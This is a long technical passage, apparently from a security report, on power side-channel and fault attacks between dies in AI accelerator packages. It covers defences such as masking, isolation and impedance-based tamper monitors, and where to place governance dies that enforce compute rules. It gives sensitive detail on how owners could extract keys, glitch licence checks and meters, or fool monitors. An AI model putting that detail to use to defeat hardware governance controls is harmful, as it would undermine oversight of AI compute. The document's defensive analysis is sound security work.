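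Ghosh and colleagues also showed that lowering the chip's input voltage weakens their own defence. A transistor passes a nearly constant current only while there is enough voltage across it. Their chip received 1.2 volts and ran the cipher at 0.8, which left 0.4 volts across the current source. When they lowered the input far enough, the current began to vary with the cipher's activity again, and they recovered a key byte from 105,000 traces. *R-STELLAR* (2024), a follow-up paper, reports that meaningful leakage began after 3,000 traces.

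A compute die would have trouble causing such a large and lasting drop, since the steady drop in the worked example was only 10 millivolts. An owner who controls the regulator could easily cause one.

The chip therefore includes a detector that takes up less than 6% of the cipher's area and stops the cipher about 0.8 milliseconds after the voltage falls. At the tested clock speed, the cipher can complete about 1,100 encryptions in that time. This is far too few for the attack, but an attacker who could restart the cipher after each alarm would collect 105,000 traces in fewer than 100 attempts. The die should therefore count alarms and eventually block further restarts.

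### Added capacitance and noise from other chips

As in the board-level attacks, capacitors near a cipher hide short bursts of current better than slow changes. With a capacitance of 12.8 nanofarads, an extra 10 milliamperes for 10 nanoseconds would lower the voltage by about 8 millivolts. The same extra current for a microsecond would lower it by about 780 millivolts, so nearly all of that current would have to come from outside.

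Monta, Sonoda and colleagues at Kobe added this much capacitance to a chip without taking space from its transistors (*3-D CMOS Chip Stacking for Security ICs Featuring Backside Buried Metal Power*, 2021). They buried thick copper wiring in the back of the silicon, where the copper and the surrounding silicon form a capacitor. In a stack of four chips, this reduced supply voltage fluctuations by 59%.

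Monta's thesis reports how this affected leakage, which the researchers measured with an electromagnetic probe over the board's supply terminals. The four-chip stack with buried metal needed 14 times as many traces as a single conventional chip before the recordings showed a statistically significant dependence on the data, and a two-chip stack needed eight times as many. A 14-fold increase corresponds to a signal about 3.7 times weaker relative to the noise. The test detects leakage but does not recover a key. Because it compares a stack with a single chip, it also does not separate the effect of the metal from the effect of stacking.

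The gain disappeared when the probe was directly above the stack, where the four-chip stack leaked about as much as one plain chip. A single chip with buried metal leaked the most, probably because the supply current flowed through metal right under the probe. An aluminium sheet held at a clean voltage over a single chip suppressed the signal throughout 20,000 recordings. A similar shield might help against a malicious die stacked on top of a security die.

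In *Side-Channel Leakage Evaluation of Multi-Chip Cryptographic Modules*, Monta, Miki and colleagues tested whether other active chips could hide one chip's leakage. They built two modules, each with four chips containing elliptic-curve cryptography circuits. The chips were side by side in one module and stacked in the other. At the shared supply terminals, running a second chip hid part of the first chip's leakage, especially in the stack, but running a third and fourth made little further difference.

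In the side-by-side module, the other chips did nothing to hide the leakage measured directly above the chip. Monta and colleagues explain that the fields from different chips do not combine there, and that the chips' own power grids are only weakly coupled. Weak coupling should also make it harder for one die to sense another through the supply, but they did not measure that. Noise from a compute die is an unreliable defence against an attacker who can leave that die idle.

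Supply filters do not block electromagnetic pickup of the kind that Di Natale and colleagues simulated, nor do they block heat, which requires the thermal defences discussed earlier. An owner can also bring a probe close to the silicon. Nagata points out that chips mounted face down leave the back of the silicon exposed to attackers. Gu, Li and colleagues argue in *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (2016) that a stack offers some protection, because the outer layers shield the inner ones and are hard to remove without breaking the chip.

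### Reading current instead of voltage

A current meter on a security die's supply could reveal what the die was doing, even if the die never disturbed its neighbour's voltage. *AmpereBleed* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) showed how this could work on a board whose main chip combines processor cores with FPGA logic. The board has 18 sensors that report current, voltage and power for different parts of the system. With the default settings, any program on the processor could read them, so an attacker who could run one needed no administrator rights and no circuit in the FPGA.

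The researchers first tried to identify which of 39 neural networks the FPGA was running. They were right 99.7% of the time with five seconds of current readings, but only 11.6% of the time with voltage readings (guessing would give 2.6%). The regulator kept the voltage so steady that even heavy activity hardly changed the voltage readings, which were in steps of 1.25 millivolts. The current readings were in steps of 1 milliampere and changed by about 40 steps each time the researchers switched on another thousand power-wasting circuits.

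Zhang and colleagues then ran RSA on the FPGA with 17 different 1,024-bit keys. The current readings distinguished all 17 keys by how many 1s they contained, but did not reveal where the 1s were. This helps an attacker little with a random key, although Zhang and colleagues write that it greatly reduces the search. The number of 1s rose by about 64 from one test key to the next, whereas about 95% of random keys have between 480 and 544. Even the exact count would give an attacker only about 6 bits of information on average about a 1,024-bit key. The sensor also updated only every 35 milliseconds, much too slowly to show individual steps of most ciphers.

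The experiment shows that a steady voltage can hide activity from a voltage sensor without hiding it from a current meter, though it didn't involve separate dies or a specially isolated supply. A separate rail could even help the attacker, because a meter on that rail would measure the security die's current without the compute die's current added to it. In the worked example, one key bit changed the current by 10 milliamperes, which would be ten steps on the experiment's current meter if the change lasted long enough.

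Zhang and colleagues suggest allowing only privileged users to read the sensors. This would stop the attack they demonstrated, but it could also break legitimate monitoring software and would require updates on every affected device. It would not stop an owner who has administrator rights or their own meter. A designer could leave the sensor off the security die's power rail, or report only the combined current of several dies.

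### Masking

A simple masked circuit splits a secret into two *shares*: a fresh random number and the XOR of that number with the secret. If the secret is 1011 and the random number is 0110, the other share is 1101. For the next encryption the random number might be 1001, which makes the other share 0010. Each share looks random on its own, and the circuit works on both without recombining them.

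An attacker then has to combine measurements of both shares, which also combines their noise. As a rough rule, if each share has a correlation of ρ with the measurements, the attacker's best correlation with the secret is about ρ². At ρ = 0.01, the number of traces in the earlier formula rises from 280,000 to 2.8 billion.

Masking works best when the signal is weak. Halving the signal multiplies the number of traces an attack needs by four for an unmasked cipher, but by 16 for one masked with two shares. If the signal is strong and there is little noise, masking adds much less protection.

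Monta's thesis explains that simple masking also has a weakness in timing. Signals reach the gates at slightly different times, causing brief unintended transitions that can reveal the secret. Newer methods tolerate these transitions, but their security proofs assume that each share's power use is independent of the other's. A shared supply may weaken that assumption, because current drawn for one share also shifts the voltage at the circuits that process the other.

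Sen and Ghosh describe a masked AES circuit that resisted a power attack for 850 million traces, a 34,000-fold gain. They find masking generally has much higher overhead than the circuits in the table above. An owner may also be able to halt the chip and read every share, as Chypnosis demonstrated.

### Using the key less often

If the die allows only one use of its key per minute, an attack that requires 280,000 traces takes about 194 days. The attack can run unattended, so a fixed rate limit only delays a patient attacker.

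Replacing the key regularly can stop the attack. If the die switches to a new key after 10,000 uses, an attacker can collect at most 10,000 traces per key. By the same formula, the attack would then need a correlation of at least 0.053, more than five times the 0.01 that corresponds to 280,000 traces. The die can derive each new key from a master key used only for this purpose, but it then has to protect the master key even more carefully.

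The die must remember the number of uses when it loses power. Otherwise an owner could reset the count by restarting the machine.

### Detecting faults and checking results

A voltage detector compares the speed of a delay line or ring oscillator with its normal value. A clock detector needs a second timing source to detect ticks that arrive too early, too late or not at all.

An *independent clock* on the security die keeps attackers from changing the clock through an external connection and makes the die's operations harder to time. If the clock comes from a ring oscillator built from the same kinds of gates as the logic, it slows down during a voltage droop, which gives the logic more time to finish each cycle. The clock doesn't track the logic's slowdown perfectly, because a droop can end before the clock adjusts or can be deeper near the logic than near the oscillator.

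Repeating a check makes a successful fault less likely. With the 1.4% success rate that *SoK* gives for laboratory glitching, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average to defeat a single check. If the die checked a firmware signature twice and required both results to match, the attacker would need two independent faults, which would take about 5,100 attempts on average. An owner who restarted the machine once a minute would need about three and a half days to defeat two checks and about eight months to defeat three.

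These figures assume independent checks, but one long droop could disturb all of them. A random delay between checks makes this harder to arrange.

Redundant logic performs the same calculation in several circuits and compares the results. In *LoopBreaker*, Nassar, AlZughbi and colleagues used three identical adders on an FPGA to reveal timing faults. But if a droop reaches identical circuits at the same moment, it can cause the same error in all of them, which the comparison would miss. Running the copies at different times or designing them differently reduces this risk, but slows the calculation or takes more design effort.

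A security die can tolerate faults as long as it never releases a faulty result. If an RSA signature takes a millisecond, an alarm that goes off 20 microseconds after a droop leaves plenty of time to discard the signature. An AES circuit that takes 100 nanoseconds per block would have released 200 blocks by then, so it needs a faster detector or has to hold back its output until the alarm has had time to go off.

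After an alarm, the die can restart or erase its secrets. Erasing the master key stops further attacks on it, but a false alarm would ruin the die, and a customer could disable the machine by triggering the detector on purpose. A compromise is to erase only the temporary keys at the first alarm and the master key after many alarms. In either case, the erase circuit has to work at low voltage without a clock. Chypnosis exploited the failure to meet this requirement.

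### Stopping the attacker

A provider could also cut off the user who causes the droop. Nassar and colleagues did this on an FPGA shared by an attacker and a victim. When a voltage sensor detected the attack, their system disconnected the wiring in the attacker's region within about 1.5 microseconds. In *Mitigating Voltage Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs* (2021), Provelengios, Holcomb and Tessier used 36 sensors to locate the attacker on a larger FPGA and then switched off the clock in that region. This took 9.95 microseconds on average and at most about 21.

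| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| One clock cycle at 1 gigahertz | 0.001 microseconds |
| Current step in the earlier worked example | 0.01 microseconds |
| Nassar and colleagues disconnect the attacker | 1.5 microseconds |
| Provelengios and colleagues stop the attacker's clock | 9.95 microseconds on average, up to 21 |
| Realistic attacks crash the FPGA of Nassar and colleagues | At least 12 to 26 microseconds |
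| Nassar and colleagues overwrite the attacker's circuit | 200 microseconds |

A droop can be much shorter or longer than these response times. The inductive dip in the worked example lasts only for the 10 nanoseconds in which the current rises. Provelengios and colleagues recorded a slower dip, in which the voltage at the centre of the attacker's region fell from 0.9 to 0.827 volts and then settled at 0.884 volts. Each of their readings covered 10 microseconds, so this dip probably lasted at least several microseconds.

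Both systems were fast enough to prevent most crashes. Provelengios and colleagues stopped all 1,000 crash attempts that used one type of power-wasting circuit. Nassar and colleagues prevented every crash from latch-based circuits, which are hard to detect in advance, but not those from ring oscillators that filled 30% or more of the FPGA.

Neither system was fast enough to prevent most timing faults, which can happen within a single clock cycle. In Nassar and colleagues' tests, when the attacker used the most damaging switching frequency, every attacking circuit except the smallest caused timing faults in every run, with or without the defence. When the attacker chose the frequency at random, the defence reduced the chance of a fault from 90% to 42.5% in one of the more favourable cases. The sensor detected every timing fault, so the victim could at least have discarded its results.

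The clock-based system may also miss bursts shorter than 5 microseconds, and it cannot stop circuits that run without the shared clock. Cutting off the attacker can also cause a disturbance, because a sudden fall in current makes the voltage overshoot. This may explain why Nassar and colleagues sometimes saw a crash only after an attack had stopped.

On an accelerator, the equivalent would be to slow or stop the compute die. That could work against a customer if the provider controls the mechanism. But a malicious die could ignore the command, and an owner could disable the mechanism.

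### Defences against each attacker

The table applies these results to the three attackers described at the beginning. The ratings are judgements based on how each defence works, because none of these studies tested a defence against one die attacking another. The Kobe experiments did use several dies in one module, but the probe was outside it.

| Defence | Customer running code | Supplier of a malicious die | Owner with the board | Where tested |
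|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rail and ordinary regulator | Good against droops, weak against leakage | Same, and does not block fields | Weak; the owner controls the input voltage | Separate boards and simulation |
| Constant-current circuit | Strong against leakage | Strong against leakage through the supply | Strong only with a detector for lowered voltage | One die |
| Buried metal in a stack | Some help at the supply | Little help directly above the stack | Some help at the board, little above the stack | Several dies, with an outside probe |
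| Noise from other dies | Unreliable; the customer can idle the compute die | Some help if other dies are busy | Unreliable; the owner can idle the compute die | Several dies, with an outside probe |
| Restricted current readings | Strong against this method | Little; the die can contain its own sensors | None | Attack tested on one board; defence not tested |
| Masking | Strong if the signal is weak | Strong if the signal is weak | Weaker; the owner may freeze the circuit | One die |
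| Limits on key use | Strong unless a few traces are enough | Same | Same, if the count survives restarts | Calculation only |
| Voltage and clock detectors | Good | Good | Weak if the voltage falls before the alarm can act | One die |
| Repeated checks | Good | Good | Only a delay if retries are unlimited | Calculation only |
| Redundant logic | Good unless all copies fail alike | Same | Same, with unlimited retries | One die, to reveal faults |
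| Cutting off the attacker | Prevents most crashes but few timing faults | None | None | One die |

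## Can a security die use the shared supply to check its neighbours?

Isolation reduces the coupling between dies through the shared supply. Some researchers instead use this coupling, by having a trusted die monitor the supply for signs that a neighbour is misbehaving or that someone has altered it. The trusted die needs no data connection for this, so it doesn't have to rely on anything the neighbour reports about itself.

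### Passive listening

The simplest monitor records the supply voltage while the other dies work. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *SiPGuard*, use a sensor on one die to detect unusual activity on the others. A US patent application, *Runtime Security Monitoring of Hardware* (2024), describes a very similar design:

1. While the other dies run known programs in a trusted setting, a time-to-digital converter (TDC) on the security die records the voltage.
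2. These recordings train a small neural network to predict each reading from the ones before it.
3. In normal use, the security die compares the predictions with the actual readings and adds up the errors over a short period.
4. Each time the total exceeds a limit, a counter goes up by one. If the count gets too high, the die raises an alarm and can erase secrets or restart the package.

This suits a package that runs the same few programs all the time. On a rented accelerator, a harmless new program could also produce readings unlike those the network was trained on.

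According to the application, a linear regulator on each die would make little difference, because the current drawn from the shared supply would still follow each die's activity. But a TDC sensor measures voltage, and a regulator feeding the security die would hide much of that activity from the sensor unless the designer put it on the regulator's input side.

Passive listening also misses a malicious circuit that is waiting for a trigger. Monfared and colleagues point out that such a circuit is hard to detect from its power use until it becomes active.

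### Test currents

The security die can also draw a test current that rises and falls at a chosen frequency and measure how much its own supply voltage changes. This gives the supply network's impedance at that frequency, which depends on the network's physical structure even when the neighbour is idle.

Mosavirik, Schaumont and Tajik (2023), in *ImpedanceVerif*, estimate it with a ring oscillator:

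|Z| ≈ V × (f_off − f_on) ÷ f_off ÷ (I_on − I_off)

Here V is the supply voltage, f is the oscillator's frequency and I is the chip's current, the last two taken with the test load on or off. If an extra 0.5 amperes slows the oscillator by 0.5% on a 1-volt supply, the voltage has fallen by about 5 millivolts and the impedance is about 10 milliohms. The estimate is rough, but a monitor only has to detect changes in it. Mosavirik and colleagues explain that passive sensors mainly detect changes in resistance. Many alterations instead change capacitance or inductance, which affects the impedance only at certain frequencies, so the monitor has to test a wide range of frequencies.

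A neighbouring die affects the result because its capacitance supplies part of the test current. In a simplified model, the shared path has impedance Zₛ and the path through the neighbour has impedance Zₙ. The two are in parallel, so their combined impedance is ZₛZₙ ÷ (Zₛ + Zₙ). A small change δ in the neighbour's impedance then changes the measured value by

δ × (Zₛ ÷ (Zₛ + Zₙ))²

The square appears because the test signal and the neighbour's response must both travel through the shared path.

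### ChipletQuake

Monfared and colleagues tested this approach between dies on AMD's VU37P, an FPGA with three programmable dies and a memory die. On one programmable die, they built current sources from chains of logic gates, and TDCs to measure the voltage. The system switched the current sources at one frequency after another, mostly between 100 and 900 megahertz, where the interposer and the dies most influence the impedance. It then compared the readings with reference readings from the original configuration. Each trace in these experiments comes from one frequency sweep.

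| What changed | Where | Traces per set |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit: AES, a Fourier transform or a small neural network | Next die | 500 |
| The wiring layout of an otherwise identical circuit | Two dies away | 500 |
| The number of interposer links in use, 129 or 133 | Between the sensor's die and the next | 1,000 |
| A malicious circuit added to AES | Next die | 500 |

The readings differed in all four experiments. The malicious circuit came from a public collection of test cases and was designed to leak the AES key through its power use.

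The experiment with interposer links only emulated tampering. Its two designs used different numbers of links that were already in the interposer, and nobody cut, added or probed a wire. A probe on one of those wires could affect the impedance quite differently.

The result for the malicious circuit is also hard to interpret. Adding a circuit to an FPGA design can make the design software rearrange the rest, and the layout experiment showed that rearranged wiring alone is detectable. Unless the rest of the design stayed in place, some of the difference may have come from the new layout.

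### From a statistical difference to an alarm

Monfared and colleagues compared most sets of traces with Welch's t-test, which calculates

t = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the average of each set, s its standard deviation and n the number of traces. By convention, hardware security researchers treat the sets as different if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. Random noise alone would cause this about seven times in a million.

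With 500 traces in each set, t reaches 4.5 when the averages differ by only 0.28 standard deviations. The two sets overlap so much that someone who saw a single trace could guess its set correctly only about 56% of the time. Averaging 500 traces reveals this difference, but it also reveals any other small change between the sets, such as a slight drift in temperature. Collecting more traces makes this worse, because with 50,000 per set, a harmless drift of 0.03 standard deviations would push t over the limit.

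Even without drift, a monitor that ran constantly would raise false alarms. In the ChipletQuake setup, collecting 500 traces at 50 frequencies took about 65 minutes, much of it spent transferring data. If the noise at each frequency is independent, about one check in 3,000 would exceed the limit at one or more frequencies by chance. At that rate, a single machine would raise a false alarm about every four months, and a thousand machines would raise seven or eight a day. Raising the limit would easily fix this but would not correct for drift.

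When Monfared and colleagues measured the unaltered AES circuit a second time, t stayed within the limits. One repeat is far too few to estimate how often a monitor would raise a false alarm. That would take measurements of many devices over months, at different temperatures and under different workloads, counting both false alarms and missed alterations.

### Where the reference comes from

An impedance check needs a reference reading from a state the user trusts. *SenTrojan* (2026), a study of malicious circuits in sensors, makes the same point and adds that circuits with fewer modifications change the impedance less.

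The need for a clean reference is a serious problem if the attacker supplies the malicious die. The malicious circuit is already there when the package manufacturer records the reference, so later readings will match. Monfared and colleagues avoided this problem because they could load an FPGA first without the malicious circuit and then with it, but nobody can temporarily remove a circuit from a die with fixed logic.

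A reference from a different, trustworthy package may not help, because no two packages are exactly alike. *PDNSig* (Zhu, Cao and Zhang, 2023) identifies individual cloud FPGAs by differences in their power delivery networks. It applies a varying load and calculates the impedance at different frequencies from the voltage response. *PhasePrint* (2025) uses differences in gate timing instead, and identifies FPGAs with over 99% accuracy among 300 devices in Amazon's cloud. Such differences can reveal that someone has replaced a part. But if a small malicious circuit changes a device less than genuine devices differ from each other, comparing two devices will not reveal the circuit.

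Designers who are mainly worried about replaced dies can instead check the identity of dies by measuring signal delays between them, as Deric and Holcomb do in *Know Time to Die*. Unlike an impedance check, this requires wires that connect the dies.

### Tampering by the owner

The reference is less of a problem when the attacker is the machine's owner, because the manufacturer can record it before selling the machine. Mosavirik and colleagues tested whether a chip could then detect preparations for a physical attack. They put their sensor on a small single-die FPGA and altered its board or package in several ways.

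| Change | Largest shift in average impedance (milliohms) |
|---|---|
| None; same board measured at another time | 1.67 |
| Three capacitors removed | 3.83 |
| Eight smaller capacitors removed | 5.95 |
| Oscilloscope probe connected | 6.05 |
| Electromagnetic probe held near the chip | 13.65 |
| Package partly polished away | 18.49 |
| Small resistor added to the supply line | 52.08 |

A single threshold separated the altered boards from the untouched ones without a false alarm, although this analysis left out the oscilloscope probe. These results are encouraging, since several of the attacks described earlier began with removing capacitors or attaching instruments. But all measurements took place at room temperature, and nobody was trying to deceive the sensor.

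An owner could try in several ways:

- *Temperature.* Heat changes both the sensor and the impedance. Mosavirik and Tajik, in *BackMon*, use separate references for different temperatures, and tested their sensor in a thermal chamber. Beside a large compute die, the heat may be so uneven that one thermometer reading is not enough to choose the right reference.
- *Load.* Other chips on the same supply disturb the measurements. Mosavirik and colleagues suggest measuring before those chips start, or setting a higher limit, which makes detection less certain. An owner who keeps the compute die busy could prevent a clean measurement, so the security die would have to refuse to work until it got one.
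- *Board.* The sensor works only while it has power, so an owner can alter the board with the machine switched off. The alteration would still show when the power returned. Mosavirik and colleagues argue that even putting the same part back would not restore the original reading, because the solder would be different.
- *Supply.* Connecting a new voltage source should also change the impedance. But in the attack on Intel's enclaves, Chen and colleagues sent commands to the existing regulator through its control wires, which may hardly affect the impedance of the power path. The voltage changes themselves can also be too brief to detect, since one sweep by the sensor in *ImpedanceVerif* takes seconds.

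Mosavirik and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the measuring circuit, even through fault injection. A governance die can't rely on that assumption, because the check ends with a single comparison that a glitch could defeat, as it could in a firmware check.

### Repairs, ageing and imitation

If replacing a capacitor permanently changes the impedance, a legitimate repair does too. Mosavirik and Tajik designed their sensor to detect the removal of a fan or heat sink, which technicians sometimes have to replace. Maintenance would be very expensive if the die erased its keys after every such repair. The manufacturer could let an authorised technician record a new reference, but an owner who gained access to that procedure could use it to approve their own tampering.

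Ageing causes a similar problem more slowly. Many ceramic capacitors lose capacitance over the years, and transistors get slower. Mosavirik and colleagues compared readings from different days, too short a period to show whether a reference would stay valid for the life of a machine. A die that regularly updated its reference could follow these changes, but it would also accept tampering done in small steps, each below the limit.

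An owner could also try to imitate the expected readings. Mosavirik and colleagues consider this very difficult because the reference is stored inside the chip and differs between devices. However, the imitation would only need to be close enough to stay below the limit at every frequency tested.

Monfared and colleagues propose choosing the current sources, sensors and frequencies at random for each check, so that an attacker cannot simply replay old readings to a remote inspector. Their experiments used a fixed arrangement, so they did not test this. Each combination needs its own reference. At 65 minutes each, recording 1,000 references would take 45 days per device, although faster data transfer would shorten this.

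### The coupling works in both directions

The shared supply that lets a security die observe its neighbour also lets the neighbour observe and disturb the security die. Without regulators between the two dies, strengthening the coupling in one direction strengthens it equally in the other.

Impedance measurements can also be used to attack a chip. Khalaj Monfared and colleagues (2023) introduced a side-channel attack that measures a chip's impedance directly, and the Chypnosis attack used the same effect to read frozen registers. Both attacks used external instruments. A malicious compute die with current sources and sensors like those in ChipletQuake might be able to attempt a similar attack on the security die, though its readings would be much less precise.

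Better isolation does not affect every kind of monitoring equally. Suppose a designer reduces the coupling in the earlier worked example a hundredfold:

- A steady 100-ampere increase in the compute die's current now moves the security die's voltage by 0.1 millivolts instead of 10. That is less than one step of a typical TDC, but averaging could still reveal it.
- The signal from one bit of the key falls from 1 microvolt to 0.01 microvolts, so an attacker needs 10,000 times as many traces.
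- If Zₛ is much smaller than Zₙ, the change in impedance caused by an alteration to the compute die becomes 10,000 times smaller, because of the square in the formula above.

A well-isolated security die could therefore probably still detect a heavy load on the compute die, but not a small circuit that someone has added to it.

A designer could avoid part of this conflict by putting the sensor and the keys on separate dies. *Security Helper Chiplets* (Aghanoury, Ghosh and Sehatbakhsh) explores moving security functions such as monitoring onto a dedicated chiplet. That chiplet could share a rail with the compute die and send its readings over data wires to a key-holding die with its own isolated supply. The monitor would then be the die most exposed to voltage droops from its neighbour, so the key-holding die should treat missing or implausible readings as an alarm.

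## Should a governance die sit beside the compute die it controls?

Some proposals for regulating AI depend on a security processor in or near every AI chip. The processor would enforce rules on the chip's owner, such as a limit on the computing power used to train one model. The proposals differ on where to put this processor, and its location determines how much power-supply wiring and heat it shares with the compute die.

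### Where the proposals put the processor

The broadest design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip and a *guarantee processor* in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor can read everything that enters or leaves the AI chip, check it against the rules and sign statements about what the chip has done. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate system wipes the secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues warn that early versions may have to compromise on security.

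A companion report on the engineering, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), leaves open whether the guarantee processor should be a block on the AI die, a chiplet beside it, part of a memory stack, a network card or a plug-in card. The report requires the processor to do its cryptography without leaking secrets through timing or power use, and to withstand voltage glitches. It also suggests sensors in the enclosure to detect glitches and unusual temperatures. The enclosure keeps the owner's instruments out, but it does not reduce the coupling between the dies inside.

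*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) instead proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the compute die. Each block checks licences independently and controls a small piece of logic that the chip needs to work. In the main design the blocks hold only a public key, so there is no secret for a side channel to reveal. An attacker would have to glitch thousands of separate circuits to cause a useful fault, and those circuits could run their checks at random times and have their own glitch detectors. An earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), would have put the licence check in the firmware of existing chips.

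Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates both the guarantee processor and the security blocks as still needing research and development. Ansari argues that an enclosed processor is easier to protect than distributed blocks, which no single barrier covers, but that, unlike the redundant blocks, it is a single point of failure. Ansari also doubts that a block of 40,000 transistors has room for glitch detectors, constant-time cryptography and masking. However, a block that holds no secret has little need for constant-time cryptography or masking, and even 10,000 blocks of 80,000 transistors each would take up only about 1% of a large chip.

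### Two older designs

The idea of adding a trusted die to an untrusted processor goes back at least to 2010, when Huffmire, Levin and colleagues proposed stacking a security die on an ordinary commercial processor in *Hardware Trust Implications of 3-D Integration*. A trusted factory could make the security die with an older, cheaper process, and vertical connections would let the die observe or override signals in the processor below.

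Huffmire and colleagues concluded that the security die could provide useful services even if the processor was untrustworthy, as long as it did not depend on the processor. They named power and heat as two possible forms of dependence. A processor that supplies the security die's power can cut it off, and one that runs too heavy a workload can overheat the stack. They left the power problem to future work and excluded physical tampering and side channels through radio emissions.

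The later design in *2.5D Root of Trust* puts the security logic in an active interposer, so every message between chiplets has to pass through it. The company that sells the package makes only the interposer in a trusted factory and buys the chiplets on the open market. The designers decided against a separate security chiplet, partly because routing all messages through it would create a bottleneck. Their threat model also excludes side-channel and fault attacks by malicious end users, but a governance die has to resist those attackers.

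### Three places to put it

The table compares three placements. Its entries are judgements based on the physics and attacks described so far, because none of the studies cited measured the same security processor in all three.

| | Block on the compute die | Separate die in the package | Separate package on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared supply | Most; often the same power grid | Depends on the regulators; usually at least the ground | Least; usually the board's input supply and ground |
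| Shared heat | Most, directly through the silicon | Through the lid, or directly in a stack | Little |
| Connections an owner can reach | None without opening the chip | None without opening the package | The wires between the packages |
| Removal | Requires editing the compute die | Requires taking the package apart | Easiest |
| Cost | Little area, but a change to every compute die design | An extra die and more complex assembly | Lowest; can be added to existing machines |

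A governance block on the compute die itself is the most exposed to side channels. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes an attack by O'Flynn and Dewar on ARM microcontrollers that separate protected code from ordinary code. The ordinary code called the protected code to encrypt data and recorded the supply voltage with the chip's own analogue-to-digital converter. The recordings were good enough to recover keys. The attack needed no probe or custom sensor circuit, so a chip's fixed hardware can sometimes be enough for an attack. However, a microcontroller produces much less electrical noise than an AI chip, which makes a key easier to detect.

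On the other hand, an owner can hardly interfere with connections inside a die. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification covers an open-source security block that companies build into data-centre chips. According to the specification, a reasonably skilled attacker can bypass a separate security chip by intercepting its connections on the board, but a block inside the main chip is much harder to bypass.

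The Caliptra specification lists power analysis and fault injection among the attacks to consider, but it describes electrical attacks as measuring or changing signals at the package's external pins. A compute die on the same power rail is already inside the package, behind those pins. The specification leaves physical countermeasures to the company that builds Caliptra into its chip, so that company has to assess the coupling between the dies itself.

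A separate die in the package lies between these extremes. It can have its own regulator, and an owner cannot reach its data connections without opening the package. The same die could serve several products, and its maker could start from a design such as OpenTitan. *OpenTitan's Physical Security Testing Framework*, from lowRISC, confirms that the design's threat model assumes an attacker with physical access to the chip.

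A governance die in its own package on the board shares the least power and heat with the compute die, but its wires are exposed. Cryptography can prevent an owner from forging messages on those wires, but not from cutting them, so the compute die has to stop working when the messages stop. Petrie and Aarne's enclosure could protect the wires too. A separate package is also the only one of the three placements that works for machines already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, counting from when the manufacturer starts work.

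How much data the governance processor must handle also depends on its location. An Nvidia H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips and 128 gigabytes per second with the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting these streams would take about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's computing power, respectively. For the links between neighbouring chips, 3% of the H100's 700 watts is 21 watts, or 26 amperes at 0.8 volts. This is 260 times the 0.1 amperes assumed earlier for a security die, so a governance die that encrypts all this traffic would need a much larger regulator. It would also process 56 billion AES blocks per second, giving an attacker many encryption operations to record. The designer should therefore give the encryption circuits only temporary keys and keep long-term keys elsewhere.

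### What each duty needs

A governance die may have several duties, and power attacks threaten them in different ways.

| Duty | Greater danger | What one success gives the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a device key | Leakage | Forged reports from that device until the verifier rejects its key |
| Checking a licence | Fault | One unearned licence period |
| Measuring use | Fault | Extra use, up to the largest value the meter accepts |
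| Stopping computation | Fault | Unlicensed use until the next check |

The Caliptra specification makes a similar distinction. It lists side channels as a threat to each device's secret keys, and glitching as a threat to the values used to check firmware.

The device key signs reports about what the machine has done. As with AMD's attestation keys, anyone who extracts it can forge reports on another computer, so the damage continues after the attack ends. Protecting a signing circuit completely takes substantial resources. Caliptra's accelerator for signature methods meant to resist quantum computers masks only some operations and shuffles the order of others. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) quotes the accelerator's designers acknowledging that the unmasked steps leak. According to *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026), researchers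 have published a power-analysis attack on the accelerator's first release.

A licence check needs only the licensing authority's public key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names forged licences as a key risk. Signatures prevent forgery as long as the authority keeps its private key safe, but a fault during the check could make the die accept a licence with an invalid signature. The die also has to prevent the owner from reusing an old licence. In Petrie's design, each block generates a random number that the next licence must contain. Since voltage and heat can affect some random-number generators, Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

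The check on the governance die's own firmware needs the most protection. A fault during that check could let an owner load firmware that enforces none of the rules. Buhren and Krachenfels used a fault to load their own firmware on AMD's secure processor.

The meter records how much the chip has computed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites an argument for counting clock cycles, because they are fairly easy to track and hard to tamper with. If the meter counts up, a power failure that resets it to zero gives the owner a full new allowance. Petrie's blocks instead store the remaining allowance and start at zero when the power comes on, so the owner loses what was left.

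A fault can still change a stored allowance. If the allowance is a 32-bit binary number, changing its highest bit from 0 to 1 adds about 2.1 billion units. The governance die should reject any value larger than the largest licence allows and compare two copies of the allowance stored in different forms.

*Stopping computation* is safest when the compute die needs regular permission from the governance die to continue. A lost or damaged message then stops the chip, whereas if the governance die sent a signal only when the chip had to stop, losing that signal would let the owner keep computing. Another reason Petrie chose this approach is that nobody can reliably send an off signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded location.

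The governance functions do not have to share a die. Licence checks, the meter and the logic that stops the chip need no secret, so a designer could put them on the compute die, where they are hard to remove. The device key would benefit most from a separate die with its own regulator. But that die would then sign measurements it did not make, so a fault in the meter would produce a false report with a valid signature.

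### Limiting what one success is worth

A designer can assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the benefit of each one.

OpenTitan's *Secure Hardware Design Guidelines* advise against secrets that many devices share. If extracting a key takes 30 days of laboratory work, an owner of 10,000 chips that share one key has the key for all of them after 30 days, whereas extracting a separate key from each chip would take 82 years even with ten sets of equipment. Verifiers also have to know which key belongs to which machine, because otherwise the owner could use one stolen key to make false reports about all the other machines.

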